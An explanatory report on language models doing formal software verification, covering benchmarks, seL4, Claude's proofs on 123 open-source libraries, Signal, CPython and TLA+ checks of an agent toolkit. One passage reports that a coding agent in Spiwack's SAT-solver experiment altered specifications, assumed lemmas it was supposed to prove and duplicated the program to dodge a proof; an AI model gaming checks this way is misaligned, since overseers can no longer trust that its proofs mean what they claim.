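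The tasks are also small, and most have solutions under 100 lines. Proofs about real software depend on definitions and libraries specific to each project. To test models on such proofs, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 proof obligations from existing Lean projects in *VeriSoftBench*, and found that models specialized in mathematical proofs did poorly on them. Yao's 95% therefore shows that models can handle small, self-contained functions, but gives little evidence of how they would perform on large codebases.

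### How many attempts to allow

Anyone who runs such a loop has to decide when to stop trying. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) offer a simple formula in *The 4/δ Bound*. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, getting it to compile, finding the loop invariants, and getting the solver to prove the result. They assume that each attempt passes the current stage with the same probability δ, and that the model repeats the stage if it fails.

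Let E be the expected number of attempts for one stage. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and the wait starts again:

```
E = 1 + (1 − δ) × E,   so   E = 1/δ
```

If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. When δ is 0.2, that is five attempts per stage and 20 for the whole task. The chance that a stage is still unfinished after k attempts is (1 − δ)^k. As long as δ is above zero, this chance shrinks towards zero as k grows, so every task eventually succeeds.

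The 4/δ figure that Dantas and colleagues describe as a ceiling for planning is an average. With δ at 0.2, the average is 20 attempts, and a user who stopped every run there would abandon 41% of the runs that would eventually succeed. About one run in a hundred needs more than 47 attempts.

The paper reports that 90,000 trials matched the formula. In these trials, a computer drew random numbers from the distribution that the formula assumes, without using a language model or a verifier. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. They confirm the arithmetic but can't show that real models behave this way, which the researchers leave to future work.

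Yao's results allow a rough test. This is how GPT-5.4 progressed on the 62 binary arithmetic tasks:

| Calls | Unsolved at the start | Solved during these calls | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 11–20 | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 21–30 | 42 | 22 | 52% |
| 31–40 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 41–50 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Yao suggests that the model became anchored, meaning it kept extending its first idea and made progress only after giving it up. If so, the attempts aren't independent, because each one depends on what the model tried before. The table doesn't prove this. A task with several stages would also start slowly under the formula, and the hardest tasks would naturally be left until last.

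The results for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini are clearer evidence against a single δ. It solved eight of the same 62 tasks within the first ten calls per task, but only three more in the next forty. If every call had the same chance of solving any remaining task, it would have solved about 31 in total. Its chance of success must have been close to zero on most of the tasks it failed.

Sometimes the chance of success, δ, is exactly zero. The Berkeley and AWS model was given a specification that no program could satisfy, so more attempts could not have helped. Eventual success is guaranteed only if δ is above zero, which users usually can't check in advance.

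The formula also assumes that the model never has to go back a stage, but a failed proof may mean that the code is wrong. If δ were 0.2 and every failure at the last stage sent the model back to the beginning, each round would take on average 15 attempts to reach the last stage and one more to try it. The model would need five rounds on average, so the expected total would be 80 attempts instead of 20.

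Anchoring is hard to fix by starting afresh. Yao built several systems in which one copy of the model directed others to try different strategies. The best of them solved 88.2% of the 423 tasks, compared with 95.0% for the plain loop. New copies that started without the earlier conversation spent much of their time repeating library searches. A fixed budget is still sensible, but a user should base it on measured results from similar tasks rather than a single estimate of δ.

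### Who writes the specification

Two of the benchmark's sources, *VERINA* and *CLEVER*, originally asked models to write specifications as well as code, but the vericoding team removed the specification-writing task. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests specification writing directly. An agent receives an ordinary Python program and has to write a Lean version, decide which theorems about it are worth proving, and prove them.

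Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced Lean files that all passed Lean's type checker, but the theorems in them covered only about a tenth of what human-written theorems for the same programs did. No agent in the comparison scored above 0.156 for coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact scores are uncertain because they came from a language model whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of human raters, but the gap is still large enough to matter. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of Yao's tasks when given the theorem, but usually left out most of what mattered when it had to choose its own.

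One way to involve people who can't read Lean is to make the specification look like ordinary language. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. The user's request becomes a formal query in English-like wording, and the user confirms that it is what they meant. A language model then writes the Ansible program, and Astrogator works out what the program would do and compares this with the query.

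Formal verification can catch mistakes that a user would probably miss. In one task, the program had to set an environment variable, a named value that other programs read. Some generated programs searched the settings file for any line beginning with the variable's name, without checking for an equals sign after it. A program meant to change `key` could therefore overwrite `keys`.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Rejecting a correct program does little harm, since the model can write another, but a missed error could reach a real machine. The query can also be incomplete. For example, a request to create a file may not specify its owner, so a program could satisfy the query and still choose the wrong one. The approach depends on Ansible's narrow purpose, which lets the query use the same concepts as the user's request.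 Councilman and colleagues doubt that their method of checking programs would work for every language.

For general programming, someone still has to write the specification by hand. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment for the software company Tweag in building a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Arnaud Spiwack, whose doctoral thesis was on formal proofs, wrote the specifications and a few type definitions in Rocq, and a coding agent wrote nearly everything else.

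The agent was good at proofs. It added lemmas in other files when a proof needed them, repaired the affected proofs when the code changed, and produced a counterexample when it concluded that a claim was false. Spiwack found using the agent considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand.

But he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof. The solver's main requirement was simple, but proving it needed an invariant about 50 lines long. He forgot parts of it, and the agent spent a long time on proofs that couldn't succeed. The agent also altered specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. He also had to keep reading the code, because the specification didn't include a speed requirement and the agent often wrote slow code.

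Spiwack estimates that the proofs used about a hundred times as much computing as the code, and he usually used up a week's allowance in under two days. The proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and he no longer understood it well enough to simplify it. This was one small project by one person, and he chose the most extreme division of labour. Still, the conditions should have been favourable, because he is a proof expert and the problem had an unusually clear specification.

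### Whether everyday software will follow

Kleppmann bases his prediction that verification will become mainstream mainly on cost. He argues that for most software, proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If models make proofs cheap, more software will be worth verifying. He expects that programmers will eventually have as little reason to read AI-written code as they now have to read compiler-generated machine code.

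Sceptics answer that proofs were never the main obstacle. They say most organisations don't decide precisely what their software should do, and many struggle even to keep their tests passing. Making proofs easier to produce, they argue, won't get these organisations to agree on a formal specification or delay a release that violates it. Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications takes expertise, but he points out that it is much quicker than writing proofs by hand, and he expects models to help by translating between formal and ordinary language.

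An AI-written specification is useful only if someone can check it. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, Congdon (2025) argues that reviewing one is useless without enough knowledge of the formal language. He quotes the TLA+ advocate Hillel Wayne, who suggests that all the world's TLA+ experts would fit in a large school bus. The VeriBench results also suggest that it is risky to let a model choose the theorems.

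Supporters have a better reply, which is that a specification doesn't have to be complete. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* argues that verifying only the key parts of a system can still make it much more reliable. Some useful properties are easy to state:

- The program never reads outside an array.
- Decoding an encoded file returns the original file.
- The new version of a function gives the same results as the old one.

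An organisation can adopt any of these without first settling what its product is for. The last one even uses the existing program as the specification. It also suits changing code that already has proofs, which Spiwack found was the work agents did best.

A partial property doesn't always need a proof, though. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a 2024 talk by a developer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, favours property-based testing, in which software generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each. For the linear search, a programmer could state that the target is at any position the function reports. Random lists and targets would probably expose the early-stopping bug within a few tries, without anyone having to find a loop invariant.

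Random tests are unlikely to find a bug that appears for only one input in a billion. Such a bug may not matter in an internal reporting tool, but if a program reads files from strangers, an attacker can search for the input that triggers it. A proof that a program never reads outside an array is therefore much more useful for a program of this kind.

Even then, the proof may cover only part of the system. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an article from a company that specializes in formal methods, argues that the remaining bottleneck is the lack of connections between tools. Real software combines several languages, a compiler and an operating system, and a proof in one tool usually can't be used in another. As proofs become easier to produce, they are therefore likely to spread first in self-contained components with stable requirements, such as file parsers and cryptographic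 libraries.

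## From seL4 to 123 open-source libraries: what a proof costs

seL4 is the best-known example of what formal verification cost before language models could help. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, describe a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Its proof took roughly 20 person-years and fills some 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That comes to 23 lines of proof, and about half a working day, for every line of C.

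The proof works by refinement. An abstract specification states what each kernel operation may do, a more detailed one describes how, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The C code uses a particular rule to pick one, and the proof shows that its choice is always permitted.

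*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the seL4 proof rules out kernel crashes and operations whose effect the C language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. Later proofs showed that programs can't read or change data without permission.

The original proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there, though the hardware still does.

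In their 2009 account of the project, seL4's developers attributed about nine of the 20 person-years to tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. They expected the proof of a similar kernel to take six person-years. They also reported that adding a new kind of permission, which disappears after one use, changed less than 5% of the verified code. Repairing the proofs still took about a person-year, because many had relied on facts about permissions that were no longer true. The effort needed to change verified code therefore depends more on how many proofs rely on the changed part than on how many lines change.

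### Language models on seL4's own theorems

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this work a small language model could do. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with a machine-written explanation. A company could run a model of this size on its own machines. The model then had to prove 660 theorems whose proofs the team had kept out of the training data. It wrote each proof whole, without seeing Isabelle's response to the individual steps. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted at least one of up to 256 attempts.

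| Attempts allowed per theorem | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 245 | 37.1% |
| 64 | 306 | 46.4% |
| 128 | 330 | 50.0% |
| 256 | 341 | 51.7% |

The number of attempts gives a rough idea of how much work a proof takes. The first five attempts at each theorem produced 245 proofs from at most 3,300 attempts, or about 13 attempts per proof. Doubling the limit from 128 to 256 added only 11 theorems. Between those limits, the model made 40,832 attempts on the 319 theorems it never proved, so each additional theorem took more than 3,700 attempts. The model probably couldn't prove most of the remaining theorems, much as GPT-5.4-mini kept failing the binary arithmetic tasks in Yao's experiment.

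For each theorem, the model also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, which is help that a person starting a new proof wouldn't have. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The 341 successful proofs were short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. On the theorems that connect the kernel's design to its C code, the model proved only 13 of 46.

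A month later, He and colleagues reported better results with a system that works one step at a time. A language model proposes the next step, and Isabelle tries it. If Isabelle rejects the step, ordinary software tries to repair it by swapping in another tactic or a similar lemma. Other tools look for counterexamples so that the system doesn't waste time trying to prove false intermediate claims. If the search gets stuck, an older Isabelle tool called Sledgehammer looks for useful lemmas in the library and tries to finish the proof. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in its test set. The two teams used different selections of seL4 theorems, so the gap between 51.7% and 77.6% may partly reflect easier theorems.

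He and colleagues also had experts work with the system, which reduced their proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. This figure is more useful than a success rate for estimating effort, because it reflects the work left for people. But it covers only proof writing. In both experiments, seL4's developers had already written the specifications and broken the main result into thousands of smaller theorems, which was a large part of the original work.

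### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published a project that avoided most of this preparation by starting from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source software.

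A fuzz test feeds a program semi-random inputs and waits for it to crash. It needs a short piece of code, called a harness, that passes the input to the library. cJSON, a small C library for reading and writing the data format JSON, is a simple example. Stripped to its essentials, a harness for it looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  cJSON *tree = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
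  cJSON_Delete(tree);
  return 0;
}
```

The harness gives the bytes to cJSON's parser, frees the memory that the parser used, and returns. It contains no expected answer, because the only expectation is that nothing goes wrong, whatever the bytes are. That is already most of a specification. In simplified form, the theorem reads:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
  if the modelled machine runs the compiled harness on this input,
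  the program exits normally
```

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a programmer-written check that stops the program if it fails.

Unlike fuzzing, a proof covers every possible input. Ten bytes of input can take 256^10, or about 10^24, different values, and a fuzzer that tried a million of them per second would need almost 40 billion years to test them all. Real fuzzers do much better than blind guessing because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. But a bug that needs an unusual combination of bytes can remain undetected through years of fuzzing.

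The guarantee has a precise scope:

- It covers 239 entry points, meaning 239 harnesses, in 123 libraries.
- Inputs have to be under 64 MB.
- The program runs in a single thread.
- The program is statically linked, so all the library code it needs is in one file.
- The processor and operating system are models of RISC-V, an open processor design, and of Linux, with a fixed memory budget.

The proofs cover about two entry points per library, which leaves out many of the ways other programs use these libraries. The cJSON harness above only reads JSON, so its proof doesn't cover the functions an application calls to build a JSON document piece by piece. It also doesn't cover an application that calls the right functions in the wrong order, for example by freeing the same memory twice.

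### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project. The report gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Much of this length comes from proving facts about machine code that a proof about C can take for granted. Suppose a program keeps an array of counters and adds one to the counter at position `i`. In C this is `counts[i]++`. A compiler might turn it into five RISC-V instructions, in which `a0` holds the address where the array begins and `a1` holds `i`:

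```
slli t0, a1, 2     # t0 = i × 4, since each counter takes 4 bytes
add  t0, a0, t0    # t0 = address of counts[i]
lw   t1, 0(t0)     # read the counter into t1
addi t1, t1, 1     # add one
sw   t1, 0(t0)     # write it back
```

For memory safety, a proof about the C code has to show that `i` is at least 0 and less than the length of the array. A proof about the instructions also has to show that the results of the multiplication and addition don't exceed the largest number a register can hold, because a larger result would wrap around to a wrong address. Memory at this level is one long row of bytes rather than separate named variables, so the proof must also show that the last instruction changed only these four bytes. Otherwise, what was already proved about the rest of memory, including the current function's saved return address, might no longer hold.

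Besides the library, the compiled program contains the parts of musl, a small implementation of the standard C library, that it uses to reserve memory or copy text. The instructions in those parts need proofs as well.

In return, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base. If it introduces a bug while translating the C code, the bug is in the instructions, and the proof fails. For the same reason, the method works on existing software without a rewrite in a language designed for verification.

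### When a proof fails

In some cases, the theorem was false because the library had a bug, and Claude had to patch the library before it could prove the theorem. The proof then covers the program compiled from the patched source, so people who keep using the unpatched version get no guarantee from it.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML data. Certain inputs make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. The bug is now listed as CVE-2026-56132 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Claude also found errors in program logic. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

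These bugs are good evidence that the theorems are nontrivial, because a specification that any program satisfies would never have exposed them. The bugs are useful even to someone who doubts the proofs, since a developer can confirm a bug by running the program on the input that triggers it.

Rocq's kernel checks the finished proofs, so unless the kernel itself has a flaw, a mistake by Claude only wastes time. The trusted base also includes the theorem statement and the models of the processor and operating system.

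### Human and machine costs

Lines of proof are easy to count, so they are a tempting way to compare projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives such a figure for CompCert, the verified C compiler, which can stand beside those for seL4 and the 123 libraries:

| Project | Who wrote the proofs | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | 8 per line of the compiler |
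| seL4 | People | 23 per line of C |
| 123 libraries | Claude | 33 per RISC-V instruction |

One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer per line of source code than the table suggests. They also prove less. seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while most of Claude's show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways.

Proof length is a poor measure of effort. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, but no team would have attempted a proof in that form. People keep proofs short because writing and repairing them takes a lot of work. They look for a lemma that covers many cases, whereas a machine can prove each case separately. The extra length increases the computing time Rocq needs to check the proof and makes the proof practically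 unreadable.

Labour is a better basis for comparison. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that Google DeepMind published in November 2026 about the software behind the messaging app Signal. The project took four weeks, according to a Wired article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. If all nine authors had worked on it full time, that would be 36 person-weeks, less than a twentieth of the time seL4 took. This comparison somewhat favours the AI system, because almost half of seL4's 20 person-years went into tools, whereas the four weeks may not include the time DeepMind spent building its own system and don't include the price of the computing.

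Computing is a real expense, as Spiwack found with the SAT solver. The seL4 experiments also suggest that costs will vary from proof to proof, so an average could be misleading for anyone who needs to prove a particular difficult theorem.

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change the economics of verification. For programs of the size that Claude handled, his prediction largely came true over the next ten months, and 239 of them now have proofs that no one would have paid people to write. Anthropic extrapolates further, presenting formal verification as no longer impractical for most real projects. But a web browser is thousands of times larger than a program of 18,000 instructions, and nobody has shown whether the cost of a proof grows in proportion to program size or faster. Chaudhuri and colleagues are more careful, writing that their results *suggest* AI can make verification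 practical for real-world systems.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions. Fixing a spelling mistake in an error message may change the text's length and move other data to new addresses. A new compiler version can reorder instructions throughout the program, even if the source code hasn't changed. A new compiler doesn't affect a proof about the C source, such as the main part of seL4's proof.

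This would make proofs about machine code hopeless for people to maintain, because a developer can't repair 600,000 lines that nobody has read. A language model can re-prove the parts that fail, or start over. The specification needs no work as long as the library's interface stays the same, because it comes from the harness, which then doesn't change either.

Maintenance then takes computing time instead of expert labour, and it has to be repeated with every release. A project that publishes a new version each month would have to repair its proof twelve times a year or accept that the proof covers an old version. The share of a proof that still holds after a typical update therefore matters to anyone planning to use this method. If most of it holds, later proofs could take far less computing time than the first.

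Building general tools is also more worthwhile when many proofs reuse them. A finished model of RISC-V or lemma about musl's memory functions can serve every program that depends on it. seL4's developers expected to save effort in the same way on a second kernel, but Claude could spread the work over 239 programs.

### From RISC-V to x86

Few people run these libraries on the kind of system that Anthropic and Theorem modelled. Most computers have x86 or ARM processors, and most Linux programs use glibc, a larger and more complicated C library than musl. These programs are usually linked dynamically, meaning they load shared libraries when they start, so the code that runs depends on which versions are installed. A proof about one fixed file doesn't cover all of that code.

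The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started working on x86 binary verification in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof on October 30. To the team's knowledge, it is the first published machine-checked proof about a Linux process running an x86 program with glibc from start to finish (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The team wrote its model and proofs in Lean, with help from language models and expert guidance.

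x86 has a much more complex set of instructions than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. Before a C program reaches `main`, the function where the programmer's own code begins, glibc typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One of the functions it calls is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, this function has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version that glibc selects for the processor Zellic used has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it compares many characters at once. Even a trivial program has to get through this code, so even a trivial proof has to cover it.

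Zellic proved that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck before `main`, but the theorem limits what such a run can do, including what it can print. The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that Linux never refuses the program memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program must also be single-threaded and statically linked.

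This result shows that verification can succeed despite the complexity of x86 and glibc, but it demonstrates only feasibility, and its scope is much narrower than that of the 123 libraries. Together with the Signal proof, which covers ARM code, it suggests that the choice of processor is the easiest of the limitations to overcome.

Multithreaded programs are harder to verify because a proof has to consider what every other thread might do between any two instructions. Suppose two threads use the five instructions from the counter example to add one to the same counter, which stands at 5. Both may read the 5 before either writes, and both then write 6, so one of the additions is lost. In a single-threaded program, the counter can't change between the read and the write. OpenNET lists multithreading among the risks that the project on the 123 libraries leaves unformalized, along with dynamic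 linking and faulty hardware.

### Beyond not crashing

A program can do the wrong thing without crashing. A web server might show one customer another customer's orders, and a fuzzer would not detect this unless someone had specified what to check for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes does not rule them out either.

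A theorem of this form can also cover whether the code gives correct results, though, because a failed assertion counts as a crash. A programmer could extend the cJSON harness to print the parsed document, parse the printed text, and assert that the two parsed documents are equal. A proof that this harness never fails would show that cJSON's printing and parsing agree on every input the harness covers. Anyone who can write a test can write this kind of specification, but someone has to think of the rule first, and an assertion can only check what the program can compute as it runs.

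Claude also proved some richer properties. According to OpenNET, one proof shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression conforms to the format's published standard. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Such a test checks the specification, since the proof can't show whether the specification describes Python correctly.

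Signal is the strongest example so far of proofs about what a program is supposed to achieve. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved several security properties of compiled code from `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's encryption. Two of them concern stolen keys. Forward secrecy means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read older messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation can become private again after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged new keys. A program could violate both properties and still pass every fuzz test, because neither has to do with crashing.

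EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small test program for setting up conversations and exchanging messages between two people, not all of `libsignal`. The proof doesn't cover group chats or establish that Signal as a whole is secure.

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. That could mean the code is sound or the specification is too weak to expose problems, so they also ran their system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and showed that these versions could not satisfy the specification. This makes a vacuous specification much less likely, but it only tests for the kinds of mistakes people have already discovered.

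### What people still have to review

The Signal proof consists of about 6.5 million lines of Lean. It relies on specifications and a model of the ARM processor, which total about 26,000 lines and which Lean can't check for correctness. People therefore have to review only about one line in 250. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem mean something other than what it appears to mean.

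Leip points out that once a processor model and a proof checker exist, every later proof can reuse them, so only the statements about each new program need fresh attention. Processor models are also easy to test by running the same instructions on a real chip and comparing the results. A specification can be tested this way only if another program already does the same job.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) show in *Formalizing CPython* how much review can be necessary. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and prove something about it. In their first attempt, they asked for at least one proof about every function. All the proofs were valid, but fewer than half of the functions that a separate AI agent checked passed its review. A typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero,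 which is also true of a function that always crashes.

They then made the review stricter by having the agent check whether a broken version of the function could also pass. In one file of 142 functions, the first review accepted none, the second accepted two, and the count reached 135 after five rounds. In some other files the count fell between rounds because the reviewer found that an accepted theorem was wrong about real Python, so the theorem and everything that relied on it had to be removed. By November 2026, the project had 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

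One of the mistaken theorems was about a Lean copy of Python's fast JSON encoder that treated every request for memory as successful. The theorem was true of the copy but false of real Python, where a 16-terabyte string would not fit in memory. Zellic makes a similar assumption about Linux but lists it as a condition of the theorem. A reviewer can then decide whether the condition holds on a particular computer, whereas an assumption buried in a model may go unnoticed until somebody compares the model with the real program.

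Using one AI agent to review another's work, as Andrews and Zhang did, makes such comparisons less work, but no kernel checks the reviewer's verdict. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree with Kleppmann that the difficulty moves to the specification, and add that it also moves to models and assumptions. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that does this kind of work for clients, but the figures from CPython support it. The agents could produce valid proofs from the first round, and most of the later effort went into making the theorems worth proving.

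## Finding bugs in an agent toolkit with Lean and TLA+

A formal model that nobody has shown to match the real program can still be useful, because it can point to bugs that developers then confirm in the code. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted about using Claude Opus 5.5 this way on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude formalized the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed race conditions (bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order) and other bugs.

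*The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post drew about a million views. The post describes one person's experience and isn't a controlled experiment. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But the count of 16 pull requests doesn't show how serious the bugs were, how many of the changes the maintainers merged, how many false alarms Claude raised, or whether Claude would have found the same bugs by just reading the code.

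### A lost update

Ordinary tests often miss race conditions because a test sees only the order that happens to occur, and the unlucky one may come up once in a million runs. A model checker tries every order. Suppose two agent sessions, A and B, share a counter of finished tasks and, like the two threads described earlier, each reads it and then writes back the value it read plus one. In a simplified form of TLA+, the model looks like this:

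```
Start:     counter = 0, next[A] = "read", next[B] = "read"

Read(s):   allowed if next[s] = "read"
           seen[s]' = counter
           next[s]' = "write"

Write(s):  allowed if next[s] = "write"
           counter' = seen[s] + 1
           next[s]' = "done"

Rule:      □ (if both sessions are "done", then counter = 2)
```

The letter `s` stands for either session. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, and all other variables keep their values. The symbol □ means "always", so the rule has to hold in every state the system can reach. Either session can act first in the model.

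Each session has to read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders:

| Order of steps | Final counter |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |

Four of the six lose an update. The counter is right only if one session finishes before the other starts.

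TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, searches states instead of listing orders, which saves work because different orders often lead to the same state. All four bad orders pass through the state in which both sessions have read 0, and TLC has to explore what follows from it only once. The whole model has 13 reachable states. When TLC finds one that breaks the rule, it returns the steps that led there:

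| Step | Counter | A has read | B has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – |
| A reads | 0 | 0 | – |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both sessions have finished, but the counter is 1 instead of 2. A developer can look for the same steps in the real code, and perhaps add a pause between the read and the write so that the failure happens every time. One fix is to make the read and the write a single indivisible step, which leaves only two possible orders, both ending with the counter at 2.

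The rule would also hold if a typo stopped both sessions from ever starting, because it applies only when they are done. Mészáros and colleagues build the same mistake into an example in which several computers elect a leader. A safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, therefore needs to be paired with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Here, the liveness property would be that both sessions finish. To check it, the user has to assume that a session able to take a step eventually takes it.

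### Why the search has to stop somewhere

With n sessions, there are (2n)!/2^n possible orders, which is 90 for three sessions and 113,400 for five. The number of states grows more slowly but is still at least 3^n, because each session can be about to read, about to write, or done. For 20 sessions that is about 3.5 billion, before counting the different values the sessions may have read. Extra variables multiply the total, and a yes-or-no setting that can change at any time doubles it. The leader election that Mészáros and colleagues describe has 38 reachable states with three computers and more than a million with nine.

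Users therefore check a small version of the system, with perhaps two or three sessions. The search covers every order for that version, so a pass proves the rule for the modelled system at that size, but not at larger sizes. Suppose the developer protects the counter with a lock that admits one session at a time and stores the name of only one waiting session. The lock works with two sessions, because at most one ever waits. With three, C's name can overwrite B's while A holds the lock, and B then waits forever. Small checks are still worth running, since many race conditions, like the lost update, need only two participants.

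Lean can check a proof that covers any number of sessions. For the repaired counter, the invariant is that the counter equals the number of sessions that are done. Both are 0 at the start, and each step adds one to both, so when all n sessions are done, the counter is n.

The same argument fails for the original counter because a write sets the counter to the session's earlier reading plus one, which preserves the invariant only if no other session has written in between. The failed proof reveals the bug without anyone having to list the possible orders of reads and writes. Formalizing code in Lean can expose bugs in this way, as it did when Anthropic had Claude prove properties of the 123 libraries.

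Language models can also help move from a bounded check to a general proof. Mészáros and colleagues at Reasonable, a company that develops AI for verification, report that its agents produced more than 3,000 machine-checked proofs in Verus from more than 16,000 pairs of TLA+ specifications and properties.

### A proof about the wrong program

Tolmach and Klaus object that a proof about a model Claude wrote does not necessarily hold for the program. Claude might leave out an error path, or assume that a function never gets called again while it is still running. In the example of the counter, Claude might see a function named `increment` and model it as one indivisible step, though the code reads and writes separately. TLC would then find no violation even though the program has the bug.

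Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models write TLA+ models of real systems. When its developers asked Claude to model how the database etcd implements Raft, an algorithm for keeping copies of data in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with etcd. For ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates computers, the AI-written model kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Leading language models almost always wrote grammatical TLA+, but it scored only about 46% on agreement with the code.

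A translation into Lean can go wrong in the same way. In another example that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers gave a translation model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the assumption is impossible, Lean would accept a proof of the false claim, just as Dafny accepts anything after `assume false`.

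Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this objection, but it doesn't depend on trusting them. Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+ and was excited by Cherny's result, also warns that correct designs don't automatically become correct code. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), he adds that some requirements can't be expressed as TLA+ properties, which describe what happens along each run. Mészáros and colleagues give the example "From any state, a new election can still be started", which needs a different logic because it is about runs that could have happened instead.

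The objection matters much less for a bug report than for a clean result. If the model is wrong and TLC reports a violation, a developer will discover the false alarm when trying to reproduce it, but if the check passes, nobody has a reason to look further. The 16 pull requests can therefore be good fixes even if some of Claude's models were inaccurate, but they give little assurance about the rest of the SDK.

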